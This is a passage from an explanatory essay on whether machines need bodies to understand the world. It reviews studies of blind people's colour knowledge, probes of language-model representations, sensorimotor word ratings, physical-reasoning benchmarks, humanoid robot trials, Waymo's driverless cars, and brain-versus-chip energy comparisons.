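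Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, rather than remembering descriptions. If they remembered descriptions, colour should have been the easiest of the three, because the sighted participants described colours in a few shared words and had much less common vocabulary for shapes. Blind participants gave bats the shape of birds and the skin of mammals, for example. Such inference works badly for colour, since a polar bear is the colour of a swan, not a grizzly.

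Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that everyday language is a poor source for the typical colours of animals, because people rarely mention, for example, that an elephant is grey. On this view, the blind participants had too little data, and a learner with much more text might do better. Results from language models partly support this. GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, while some smaller models give green for bananas, apparently because people mention a banana's colour mostly when it is unusual. However, GPT-4 isn't a clean test of learning from text alone, because OpenAI probably trained it on images too.

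Blind people do better when there is a reason for an object's colour. The Brighter Side's *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way* describes a 2021 study in which participants heard about invented objects, such as a spiky green gem or a triangular yellow gadget, and judged whether another of the same kind would have the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave the same answers, which they could not have memorised because the objects do not exist.

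In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Blind participants' estimates correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups estimated more colours for objects whose makers would want them colourful, and blind participants explained that bright colours catch a child's attention.

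So people can learn a good deal about appearance without seeing it, but they may not use what they learn in the same way as sighted people. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which blind people were less likely than sighted people to consider colour when judging how similar objects are, even if they knew that bananas are yellow.

These studies show that language can partly make up for one missing sense. They don't show that language is enough by itself, because people blind from birth still touch, hear and move. A language model trained only on text does none of these things, so it is a harsher test.

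### What a probe can find

Researchers can study what such a model has learned by examining its internal representations. When a model processes a word, each layer of the network represents that word as a list of numbers, usually several thousand, called activations. A probe is a small separate program built to predict some fact from those numbers.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents latitude. They run thousands of place names through it and record the activations $h_i$ for each place. They then choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to make the following sum as small as possible, where $y_i$ is the true latitude of place $i$:

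$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(y_i - w \cdot h_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first part is the probe's total squared error. The second part penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the sample. The researchers then test the probe on places they left out of the fitting. If its predictions are still good, the activations must carry information about latitude. As a control, they can repeat the procedure with shuffled latitudes or an untrained network, because a powerful enough probe can find patterns in almost anything.

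Early work of this type looked at colour. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, compared text-trained models' representations of colour words with a standard colour space, in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. It found a significant match, closer for warm colours than for cool ones. The models had learned part of the structure that Marmor found in blind people.

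Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could connect such a structure to something outside it. They made small grid worlds out of text characters, gave models a few examples of what "left" meant in them, and then asked about "right". Smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 could often handle directions and colours that were not in the examples. It seemed to have the relations among the words already and to need only a few examples to connect them to the grid.

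Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark then applied probes to Meta's Llama 2 models in 2023, using news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and works of art. The same kind of simple probe recovered where the places were and when the people had lived or the events had happened. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model accounted for about 90% of the variation in position. More complex probes were barely more accurate, which suggests that the model stores position in a simple form.

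But a probe can find information that the model never uses. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues altered the internal record of the board in a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and its predicted moves fitted the altered board. Such internal models can be patchy, though. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on directions for taxi rides in New York. It gave valid routes almost every time, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that do not exist, and its performance dropped when closed streets forced a detour.

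*Sophon* (2026) gives a particularly clear example of models failing to use information they contain. It tests vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, on simple geometric questions about scenes without familiar objects or textures. Models that anyone can download scored 85% to 94% on older spatial benchmarks but fell to chance on these questions, choosing at random among the possible answers. Yet probes recovered the relevant spatial information from inside the same models with at least 80% accuracy. When the scene was given as a list of coordinates instead of a picture, the models' accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher. The models could reason about space, but the information from the picture did not reach the part that does the reasoning. A small amount of extra training on the middle layers, with no body involved, brought them up to the level of the leading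 models.

Another reason for caution about probes is that a model trained on text learns about the physical world second-hand. Surveyors measured the positions of cities, and people who could see wrote about red sunsets and red-hot iron.

### Rating the feel of words

People may leave some of their experience out of what they write. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure which parts are missing. They used human ratings of 4,442 English words from two existing collections. For one, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture they are. For the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word refers to through six senses, including awareness of the inside of the body, and through actions of five parts of the body. "Flower", for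 example, has separate ratings for smell and for actions of the torso.

Xu and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. OpenAI's models kept responding that they had no body, so the researchers changed the question from how much "you" experience something to how much human beings do.

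They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the human raters put the words in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. An early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), covers only the OpenAI models and gives these figures:

| Type of rating | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven scales not tied to a sense or body part (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
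| Eleven sensory and motor scales (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easy to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot and leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

People also disagree with each other, so the journal version tests whether a model agrees with an individual person less than another person does. GPT-4 showed no credible sign of agreeing less on any of the seven general scales, on four of the six sensory scales or on two of the five motor scales. The other three models agreed less than people did on every sensory and motor scale.

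Xu and colleagues also computed the distance between every pair of words and compared the models' distances with people's, because words that are alike on one scale can differ on others. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but pasta is more like noodles when look and taste are also considered. For the OpenAI models, the match was worst on the motor scales. For the Google models, it was about equally poor on the sensory and motor scales, so the claim that movement is the hardest part rests mainly on the OpenAI models.

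The two models trained on images agreed better with people, and Xu and colleagues tested whether the images were the reason. If they were, the gains should be largest on scales closely related to vision, such as how easy a word is to picture, rather than on scales such as taste. A scale's relation to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and for 26% in how much Gemini improved on PaLM. This suggests that the images helped, but the models also differed in size and training, which the companies have not fully disclosed. GPT-3.5 also had the most room to improve on some of the visual scales. It was already at 0.90 for pleasantness, so visual training could not have helped much there.

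A later result makes the role of images more doubtful. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o-mini. Its correlation with people on the visual scale was close to zero (−0.08), even though the model also takes images as input. Extra training on human ratings raised its agreement with people on the distances between words from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58, and training on sensory ratings alone also improved the motor scales somewhat. Training on question-and-answer exercises helped much less.

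The extra training used only numbers that people had written down, with no sights or movements. The gains carried over to another language and to motor ratings, which suggests that the model already had some of the relevant knowledge but was poor at putting it on the scale. Because the ratings came from people with bodies, Wu and colleagues have shown that a machine can learn to report human experience from human reports, but not that it can do so without them.

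Models may also look more human when asked the right question. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats two experiments in which people list the properties that come to mind for an abstract word, often feelings, bodily sensations and social situations. None of 21 models had a correlation above 0.37 with the human answers, though the models came closer when asked for ratings. Google's Gemma models also had internal features that corresponded to sensation, inner states and social life. Like the blind participants who knew that bananas are yellow, the models had knowledge that did not appear in their unprompted answers.

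None of this measures how well a machine can act in the world. A physiotherapist and a novelist might disagree about how much "kneel" involves the torso, but their ratings would be a poor guide to how well either does their job.

### Working out what a scene will do

Tests of spatial and physical reasoning come closer to practical ability. The main difficulty is that a model may get the right answer without relying on the physics. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes two designs meant to prevent this. In IntPhys 2, which Florian Bordes and colleagues published in 2025, a model must tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes or passes through a solid wall. The same year, Benno Krojer and colleagues paired nearly identical videos that call for opposite answers to the same question, and gave credit only when a model got both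 right.

Most models scored close to chance on IntPhys 2, while people were almost perfect. On the paired videos, the best openly available model scored 40.2% and people scored 92.9%, with chance at 25%. Those models are more than a year old, and the tests also require skills other than physics, such as keeping track of a hidden object. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) uses a test that requires less memory, with only two frames showing a hand and one or two objects on a table.

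Newer tests have also found large gaps. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) contains 3,862 questions about 182 real scenes. The hardest ones require a model to combine several views, work out how a change would alter the scene, and answer a question about the altered scene without seeing it. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) compares models that answer in words with models that answer by producing an image.

| Test | Best model | People |
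|---|---|---|
| *SpaceCast-Bench*, 21 models | 58.0% | 87.2% |
| *Show, Don't Tell*, answers in words | 61.0 (GPT-5.4) | 87.8 |
| *Show, Don't Tell*, answers as images | 54.5 (GPT Image 2) | 87.8 |

The widest gap in *Show, Don't Tell*, about 51 points, was in working out how things look from another position. An embodiment theorist would expect trouble roughly here, since people learn how views change by walking around. Drawing the answer did not close the gap. In SpaceCast-Bench, too, generated pictures or videos of the outcome helped models less reliably than explicit three-dimensional information did.

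Simpler puzzles produce the same ranking. In *StateSight* (2026), models have to reconstruct the arrangement behind a plain computer-drawn image. People made mistakes too, but did better on average than both models on all three tasks. Results on basic mechanics are more mixed. Accuracy in *PhysicsMind* (2026) ranged from 25%, the level of guessing, to 85%. GPT-5 led on balance and levers with 70%, while a different OpenAI model scored highest on inertia. A system that understood the underlying laws should perform more evenly, though students who pass a physics course are often uneven too.

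People differ from the models in their eyes, brains and years of experience as well as in having bodies, so these gaps can't be assumed to come from lacking a body. Sophon shows that at least one such failure came from poor connections inside the model, which ordinary training could repair. Scores on new benchmarks can also rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

A better test would show two learners the same things and let only one of them act. Richard Held and Alan Hein did this with kittens in 1963. One kitten of each pair walked around a striped drum and pulled the other along in a small basket, so that both saw much the same things. Afterwards, only the walkers judged depth normally, but the riders caught up after about two days of moving freely. Acting helped the kittens learn to use what they saw. A similar comparison between AI systems would need matched amounts of data and computing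 power, which the benchmarks above do not provide.

### Necessary, useful or neither

*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes three possibilities about the sensory and motor activity that accompanies human thought. It could be necessary for knowledge, useful but not necessary, or neither. The same distinction is useful when thinking about what machines need for knowledge.

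For a wide range of facts, the evidence is strongly against the first possibility. Blind people know how colours relate to one another, and models trained on text can represent colours, places and dates. Anyone who still holds that such knowledge requires a body has to say that these learners only appear to have it, and then the claim no longer predicts what the learners will get wrong.

The second possibility fits the results best. Text contains a great deal of information about the world, but the least about things that people learn by doing and seldom describe. Xu and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their motor results, and also note that their models needed far more text than any person encounters in a lifetime. So only a weak version of the embodiment claim survives. It holds that acting in the world is an efficient way to gain some physical knowledge, especially about movement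 and changing viewpoints, and that systems without this experience have so far been worse at using that knowledge.

Developers can partly address this weakness with video, simulations and recordings from robots, which can supply some of what text leaves out. Finding out whether they supply enough requires testing how well machines handle real objects, because no test with written answers can settle the question.

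## Field evidence: robots in factories, homes and on roads

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This observation, now called Moravec's paradox, has held up. AI models have begun to prove new theorems, but the most advanced humanoid robots are still learning to make beds.

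### Evolution or missing data?

Like Brooks, Moravec looked to evolution for an explanation. Natural selection has improved the brain circuits for seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, but abstract thought is perhaps 100,000 years old. On this view, people find walking easier than arithmetic because their brains are far better equipped for it, even though walking is the harder problem. People also can't explain how they walk, so programmers had no rules to copy.

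The order in which machines gained abilities fits this explanation only loosely. Vision evolved long before language, and programs became good at recognising objects in photographs first, within a few years of 2012, once researchers had trained large neural networks on more than a million labelled pictures. Machines could not hold a fluent conversation until the 2020s, also after a large supply of examples became available.

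This suggests a rival explanation, that robots lag because people have published trillions of words but very few records of what their hands do. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, an article on Chinese factories, a general-purpose robot model typically needs tens of millions of hours of data from real machines, but only about 500,000 usable hours exist worldwide. The article gives no source for either number.

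Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, has bet on this second explanation. Its *Introducing Index* calls generalisation a data problem and presents Index, a collection of videos that people make of their everyday activities with a phone app or a wearable camera. A column by Леви in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, gives the company's figures of over 86,000 active participants a week and about 35 minutes of new video every second. That is roughly 50,000 hours a day, so ten days of filming produce as many hours as the world's estimated stock of robot data. But video doesn't record force, such as how hard someone pulls when tying a knot.

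Both explanations could be right, since animals may have evolved much of what robots have to learn from data. If robots lack only data, they should keep improving as recordings accumulate, but if Moravec was right, cameras may miss part of what makes a hand skilful.

### From camera images to movements

Many of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns pictures and an instruction into movements. Figure's *Helix* describes one with two parts. The slower part, a vision-language model, combines the camera images and the instruction into a numerical summary of the scene and the goal. The faster part uses this summary, the latest images and the positions of the robot's joints to send new movement commands 200 times a second. The robot can therefore adjust its grip while its hand is closing, without waiting for the slower part to update its summary. Figure's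 *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network, added for balance and whole-body movement. Figure trained this network on over 1,000 hours of human motion and in simulation, and used it to replace 109,504 lines of handwritten code.

Such networks learn largely by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, often hundreds of times, while a computer records what the robot's sensors register at each moment, $o_t$, and what the person makes it do, $a_t$. In the simplest form of training, developers then adjust the network $\pi$ so that its own choices, given the instruction $\ell$, stay close to the person's:

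$$\min_{\pi} \; \sum_{t} \big\lVert \pi(o_t, \ell) - a_t \big\rVert^2$$

Small errors can grow. If the hand is a centimetre off, the camera image differs slightly from those in every demonstration, the network responds a little worse, and the hand may drift further. Long tasks also give a robot more chances to fail. A robot that picks up each toy with probability $p$, independently of the others, picks up all $n$ toys with probability $p^n$. At 96% per toy, it clears a floor of 14 toys only 56% of the time.

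Physical Intelligence, another robot company, says in *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge in robotics is coping with new places and objects, rather than agility or dexterity. Brooks thinks dexterity is a much harder problem than the industry admits.

### Brooks on touch

Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, accuses the humanoid companies of collecting the wrong data. His argument runs as follows:

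1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, but only after engineers had put the data into a suitable form. They split sound into frequency bands, for example, and arranged pixels in a grid.
2. These forms came from technologies that people had developed to record sounds, pictures and words and send them to others.
3. Nobody has developed such a technology for touch, so nobody can properly record it, store it or play it back.
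4. Human dexterity depends on touch.
5. Robots that learn from videos of hands will therefore not become dexterous.

For the fourth step, Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic, and she fumbles, drops a match and takes about four times as long.

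Dreyfus had made a similar point about learning how silk feels, but Brooks's version predicts more clearly which tasks robots will fail at. However, the woman did eventually light the match, so her numb fingertips slowed her down without making the task impossible. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand, which many robots can't. The fifth step also doesn't hold for every task. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that folding towels takes only a pinching grip, a view of the cloth and a precision of one to three centimetres.

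Developers can also give robots the missing sense of touch. The Figure 03 robot has touch sensors, and Figure says the robot can pick out individual pills. Brooks mentions a group at MIT that attaches a robot hand to a glove, so researchers can record touch from the robot's fingers while a person controls them. He thinks this is a step forward but a long way from capturing what people feel.

His second objection is that companies train robots to do the wrong thing. Most models map current sensor readings directly to the robot's next action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch.

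Brooks has a commercial interest in this dispute because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids. He also has unusual experience, since one of his earlier companies sold thousands of robots with human-like upper bodies to factories.

### His forecasts and how he scores them

Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, forecast that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". This is hard to test because, as Brooks (2026) adds in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, dexterity may improve markedly in that time and still be pathetic. Holson's list of challenges for humanoids would make a better test. It includes hanging up a man's shirt that has a sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

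Brooks has graded his dated predictions from 2018 every January since he made them. In January 2026 he found that they had held up well, though he had been slightly too optimistic overall. In mid-2026 he scored seven more early, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He marked six as correct and judged that he had been too optimistic in predicting that companies would be flying tourists on suborbital trips more than once a week by 2026. He had also predicted that before 2028 no robot would give elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as getting them out of bed and washing them, and that none would carry parcels from a van into a house. He now argues that nobody will have a product that does either in time, because nobody has a convincing demonstration yet.

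Brooks's record is good, partly because most of his predictions about robots say "no earlier than" some year, so a pessimist can be right simply by choosing a late year. He also judges his own predictions, and the results depend on his definitions. He still predicts that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in part of a major city won't exist before 2032. Many passengers of Waymo's robotaxis would say they have already used one, but Brooks doesn't count the service as truly driverless because people help the cars remotely.

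Some of his other objections were too strong. In January 2026, for example, he wrote that the humanoid companies' robots had not demonstrated any practical work, but one of them had already spent months loading parts in a car factory.

### Three factory trials

Ordinary industrial robots are a long-established success. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, cites an industry count of five million in operation in 2025. Companies want humanoids for work that changes too often for a fixed arm or takes place in buildings designed for people. The figures for the three trials below come from Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, City News Service and the Italian trade publication Innovation Post.

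| | Figure 02 at BMW, South Carolina | Leju robots at ZhaoFeng, China | Xiaomi's car factory, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Placing sheet-metal parts for welding | Loading and moving wheel-bearing parts | Sorting console side panels into the order of the cars |
| Running time | Over 1,250 hours | About 1,000 hours | 8 hours 5 minutes |
| Output | Over 90,000 parts | Over 60,000 parts | Not given |
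| Success rate | Not given (target: above 99%) | Above 98% | Not given (90% in July 2026) |
| Time per cycle | Not given (target: 84 seconds) | 35–40 seconds, against about 15 for a skilled worker | Not given |
| Human interventions | Not given (target: none) | Not given | Not given |

The BMW figures give a rough estimate of the robot's speed. Each cycle used three parts, so loading 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, an average of 150 seconds each over 1,250 hours. The target was 84 seconds. Either the robot was slower than required or it spent much of its time waiting, and Figure doesn't say which. It also doesn't say how often people stepped in, although it kept a log of interventions. It reports that the forearm broke down more often than any other part.

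The missing numbers matter because Figure has overstated its progress before. In February 2025 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, claimed that a "fleet" of robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesman told Fortune (2025) that a single robot at a time was practising one task outside production hours. Live production work began around March. According to Salvador, BMW put up extra safety barriers for the trial, so the trial didn't test robots working alongside people.

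BMW was satisfied enough to continue with the newer Figure 03. The company's own announcement, Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, describes a harder job for this robot, which has to take unsorted parts from large containers and put them in order on a trolley. Neither this announcement nor Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* gives hours, speeds or success rates for the new job.

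At ZhaoFeng, a maker of wheel bearings, the robots take more than twice as long as a skilled worker. A robot could make up for this by working around the clock. At 40 seconds a part, it would handle 2,160 parts in 24 hours, slightly more than the 1,920 a worker handles in eight hours at 15 seconds each. In practice the robots ran very little. If the 1,000 hours cover all 15 of them, as the number of parts suggests, each worked about 67 hours in a year. At a success rate of 98%, a robot working without a break would also fail about twice an hour, so someone has to be there to deal with it.

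The robots couldn't hold the parts steadily when they arrived, and they needed about 15,000 practice grasps. City News Service reports that training in simulation brought the model to a score between 30 and 60, and recordings from practice sites raised it to about 80. Only data from the production line, with its oil stains and changing light, raised the success rate above 98%. This fits the data explanation of Moravec's paradox, but it suggests that each new workplace may need its own data.

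Xiaomi's trial in November 2026 tested endurance. The company released a six-minute video, sped up by as much as 100 times, in which two humanoids sort flexible plastic panels. The robots recharged after about three and six hours of accumulated work, and when one dropped a panel, a third robot on wheels picked it up. As Innovation Post points out, Xiaomi didn't say how long the charging breaks lasted, how many panels the robots sorted correctly per hour or whether people helped. On an earlier task in the same factory, fitting threaded inserts, the success rate rose from 90.2% in March to 98% in July. Practice clearly helped on that task, but the same success rate can't be assumed for sorting panels.

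Evidence is also lacking on whether humanoid robots are worth their price. The Czech news site Centrum.cz cites a consultancy's estimate that one humanoid system costs 2.2 to 4.9 million koruna (roughly $100,000 to $230,000), and says nobody has publicly shown one paying for itself on an assembly line. Customers remain cautious. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), the warehouse operator GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, but only if trials that start in 2027 go well.

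### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Engineers can prepare a factory for a robot, but homes are all different. In September 2026 Figure took a robot running a new model, Helix 2.5, into 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that the robot had never entered. It had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. Figure had trained it for these three chores elsewhere, so only the homes, furniture and objects were new.

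Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules Figure set in advance. The robot had to collect all 13 to 15 toys on the floor, and the corners of a folded towel had to meet within about an inch. A trial counted as a failure if the robot only partly succeeded or if a person stepped in for safety. The time limits were generous, at one minute per toy and three minutes per towel.

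The robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Figure also tested a version with the same design and the same training on the three chores, but no prior training on Index, and it completed about 9%. The graders didn't know which version they were watching. Because the versions differed only in that prior training, the recordings of human behaviour probably account for the gap. This is strong evidence that a lack of data explains much of Moravec's paradox, but Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results are the company's own and nobody has independently reviewed them.

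The trial also weakens Brooks's complaint from that summer that humanoids perform in "homes" that are really film sets with wide, clear walkways. It is less informative about his argument from touch, because sight may be enough for all three chores, as Holson had said of towels. The robot was slow. In one video it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

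Few households would accept a robot that fails at 44% of its chores. A person could take over when the robot gets stuck. Figure's competitor 1X is taking orders for a home robot at $20,000, or $499 a month, and Salvador reports that owners will be able to book a remote expert to supervise difficult tasks. Such a robot may still be useful, but the expert's time is part of its cost.

### Waymo's cars

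Self-driving cars are the clearest case of learning machines doing skilled physical work in public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had about 2,500 cars at the end of 2025 and provided more than 14 million rides that year with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks counts five major American cities where Waymo operated in 2025 and expects the company to reach its target of ten in 2026.

Waymo's researchers compared the first 56.7 million miles the company's cars travelled without a driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. This is the company's own analysis, and the number of serious crashes is small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The study also covers far too few miles to show whether the cars kill fewer people, because Americans drive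 roughly 80 million miles for each road death. The cars appear to do better than human drivers on total serious accidents, the measure Rapaport recommended.

The cars still need people, whom Brooks divides into three groups: customer agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who respond to a car's requests for help or tell it what to do, and gig workers who go to a car that is stuck. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Each assistant therefore covers more than 40 cars, a large saving of labour even counting the other staff.

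This arrangement works badly when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights but sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Human drivers would have dealt with the lights themselves. Brooks also reports that Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and that they caused hours of traffic jams on 4 July. He thinks the rate of human intervention will decide whether the business makes money.

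Driving takes less dexterity than housework, because a car has few controls and shouldn't touch anything except the road, so Waymo's success doesn't show that robots will soon have skilful hands. Its history gives some idea of how long it can take to turn a robotics project into a public service. Google began working on driverless cars in 2009, the general public could ride without a safety driver in part of the Phoenix area from 2020, and the service was operating in five major cities by 2025.

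### A block or a delay?

None of these trials shows a robot doing varied work in unfamiliar places at a price that competes with wages, so the weak version of the embodiment claim still stands for manual work. The trials don't support the strong version, that thinking needs a body, because these robots are much less capable than language models, which have no bodies.

Slow progress in robotics could still hold back the economy. On the harsh assumptions of the bottleneck calculation, if people still do half of all work, output can at most double, but that limit rises if software makes those people more productive. Waymo already does a simple version of this when it uses an app to send someone to close a car door for about $20. A more capable system could watch through a worker's headset camera and talk her through replacing a valve in an unfamiliar pump.

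This would help most where the scarce skill is knowing what to do, as in finding a fault. It would help much less with the feel for a tool, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Because it also adds no workers, the average manual worker would have to become two and a half times as productive for output to rise fivefold under the same harsh assumptions. That is plausible in repair work but much less so in bathing patients.

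Companies can also change the work so that it needs less dexterity. Brooks gives the example of parcels, where soft packaging and suction grippers developed together because the grippers pick up soft packages faster than any other method. He expects plenty of useful robots in fifteen years, many with wheels and simple grippers, though he calls it fantasy to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades. He therefore predicts a long delay in some kinds of work rather than a permanent limit on machines.

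Manufacturing would add to the delay even if the robots were good enough today. City News Service expects shipments of humanoids within China to rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. If shipments then doubled every year, they would not reach 64 million a year until 2036. Progress could be faster if AI takes over much of the engineering. An economy with abundant machine intelligence and a shortage of manual labor would also have a strong incentive to build better robots, because manual work would become more valuable as everything else became cheaper.

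## Measurements: the energy and data that brains and machines use

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a bright LED bulb. One of the chips that run language models can draw 700 watts, and developers install them by the thousand. Proponents of the efficiency claim infer that machines would need an impractical number of power stations to compete with brains. *Sam Altman Is Dangerously Brain-Dead*, a post in the newsletter Planet Earth and Beyond, claims that people are "astonishingly more efficient" than AI, both at learning and at each task.

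Watts measure how fast something uses energy, not how much it gets done. A bus burns more fuel per hour than a car, but less per passenger. To compare brains and machines fairly, we have to choose the same work for both, then decide whether to count the brain or the whole body, the chip or the whole data centre, and perhaps whether to include the years of learning that came before. This choice of what to count, called the system boundary, can change the answer more than a hundredfold.

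### Energy per word

People talk at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 20 × 60 / 200 = 6 joules per word. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) compared this with published measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia chips. He counted each word as two tokens, the short words or pieces of words that models read and write. On that basis, the models used significantly less energy per word than the brain.

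Other figures put the energy use of brains and machines closer together. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) gives a range of 0.36 to 7.2 joules per token, depending on model size, and takes 1.8 joules as typical. At two tokens per word, a typical model uses 3.6 joules per word and the most energy-intensive uses about 14.

The human figure depends just as much on what is counted, and on whether the person is talking or writing. Olin-Ammentorp includes the energy the brain uses to see, listen and keep the body upright while it talks, because the brain can't switch these activities off. The same reasoning would justify counting the heart and lungs. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 97 watts, or 29 joules per spoken word. Writing takes far longer than talking, and at 300 words an hour the brain alone uses 240 joules per word.

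The machines' low figures depend on sharing. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, from memory, and this takes a lot of energy. Providers therefore process many users' requests together, in a batch, and fetch the parameters once for all of them. Olin-Ammentorp approximates the energy per token in a batch of $b$ requests as

$$E(b) \approx \frac{mb + k}{b} = m + \frac{k}{b}$$

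where $k$ is the energy spent on fetching and $m$ is what each request adds. A single request bears all of $k$, while each request in a batch of a hundred bears a hundredth of it.

Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that when they sent requests one at a time, each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average as it did on a busy server. These single requests used about 10 to 33 joules a token, or 20 to 66 joules a word. A brain is much more efficient than that, and it doesn't depend on batching requests from many people. A chatbot company with millions of customers can fill its batches, but a robot that runs its model on its own computer usually can't, so the efficiency claim has more force for robots than for chatbots.

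Energy per word also doesn't show how much energy a model uses to complete a task. Many models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before giving a short answer, so a model that uses little energy per word may use a lot per answer.

### Energy per problem

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives strong high-school students three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. In 12 minutes, a brain uses 4 watt-hours (Wh) and a whole body about 19 Wh. Yang and Armour ran 86 publicly downloadable models on several tests, including 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, and measured the energy the chips used. They divided that energy, including what went into wrong answers, by the number of correct answers. The 29 configurations that got at least 80% right used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer.

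Students make mistakes too, so all the energy they use in three hours should be divided by the number of problems they solve correctly. The machine figures are too low because they cover only the chips that run the model. Google has found that the total is about 1.7 times what the chips use when it includes the other parts of its computers, idle capacity and the building's overheads.

| Who solves the problems | Energy per correct answer |
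|---|---|
| Student who solves 12 of 15, brain alone | 5 Wh |
| Student who solves 12 of 15, whole body | 24 Wh |
| Student who solves 5 of 15, brain alone | 12 Wh |
| Student who solves 5 of 15, whole body | 58 Wh |
| Most efficient model above 80%, with overhead | 2.6 Wh |
| Least efficient model above 80%, with overhead | 85 Wh |

The most efficient model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b running on a single workstation chip, uses about half as much energy as a strong student's brain. The least efficient uses more than three times as much as the student's whole body. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, so it can't have memorised the 2026 problems, although it may have seen those from 2025.

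Much of the energy that models use is waste. On the full set of tests, one of IBM's Granite models used about 27 times as much energy as a Gemma model from Google that scored slightly higher. When Yang and Armour turned on longer reasoning in models that make it optional, energy use rose 3.7-fold on average, while the typical score rose by only 4.5 points out of 100. In eight of the 44 pairs they compared, the model scored lower with reasoning on, often because it reached its length limit before answering.

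These measurements are for busy servers, and Yang and Armour could not measure closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. The measurements also cover short problems with known answers. A research problem could take a model thousands of attempts or a mathematician years, and nobody has published comparable measurements of both.

### A page of writing

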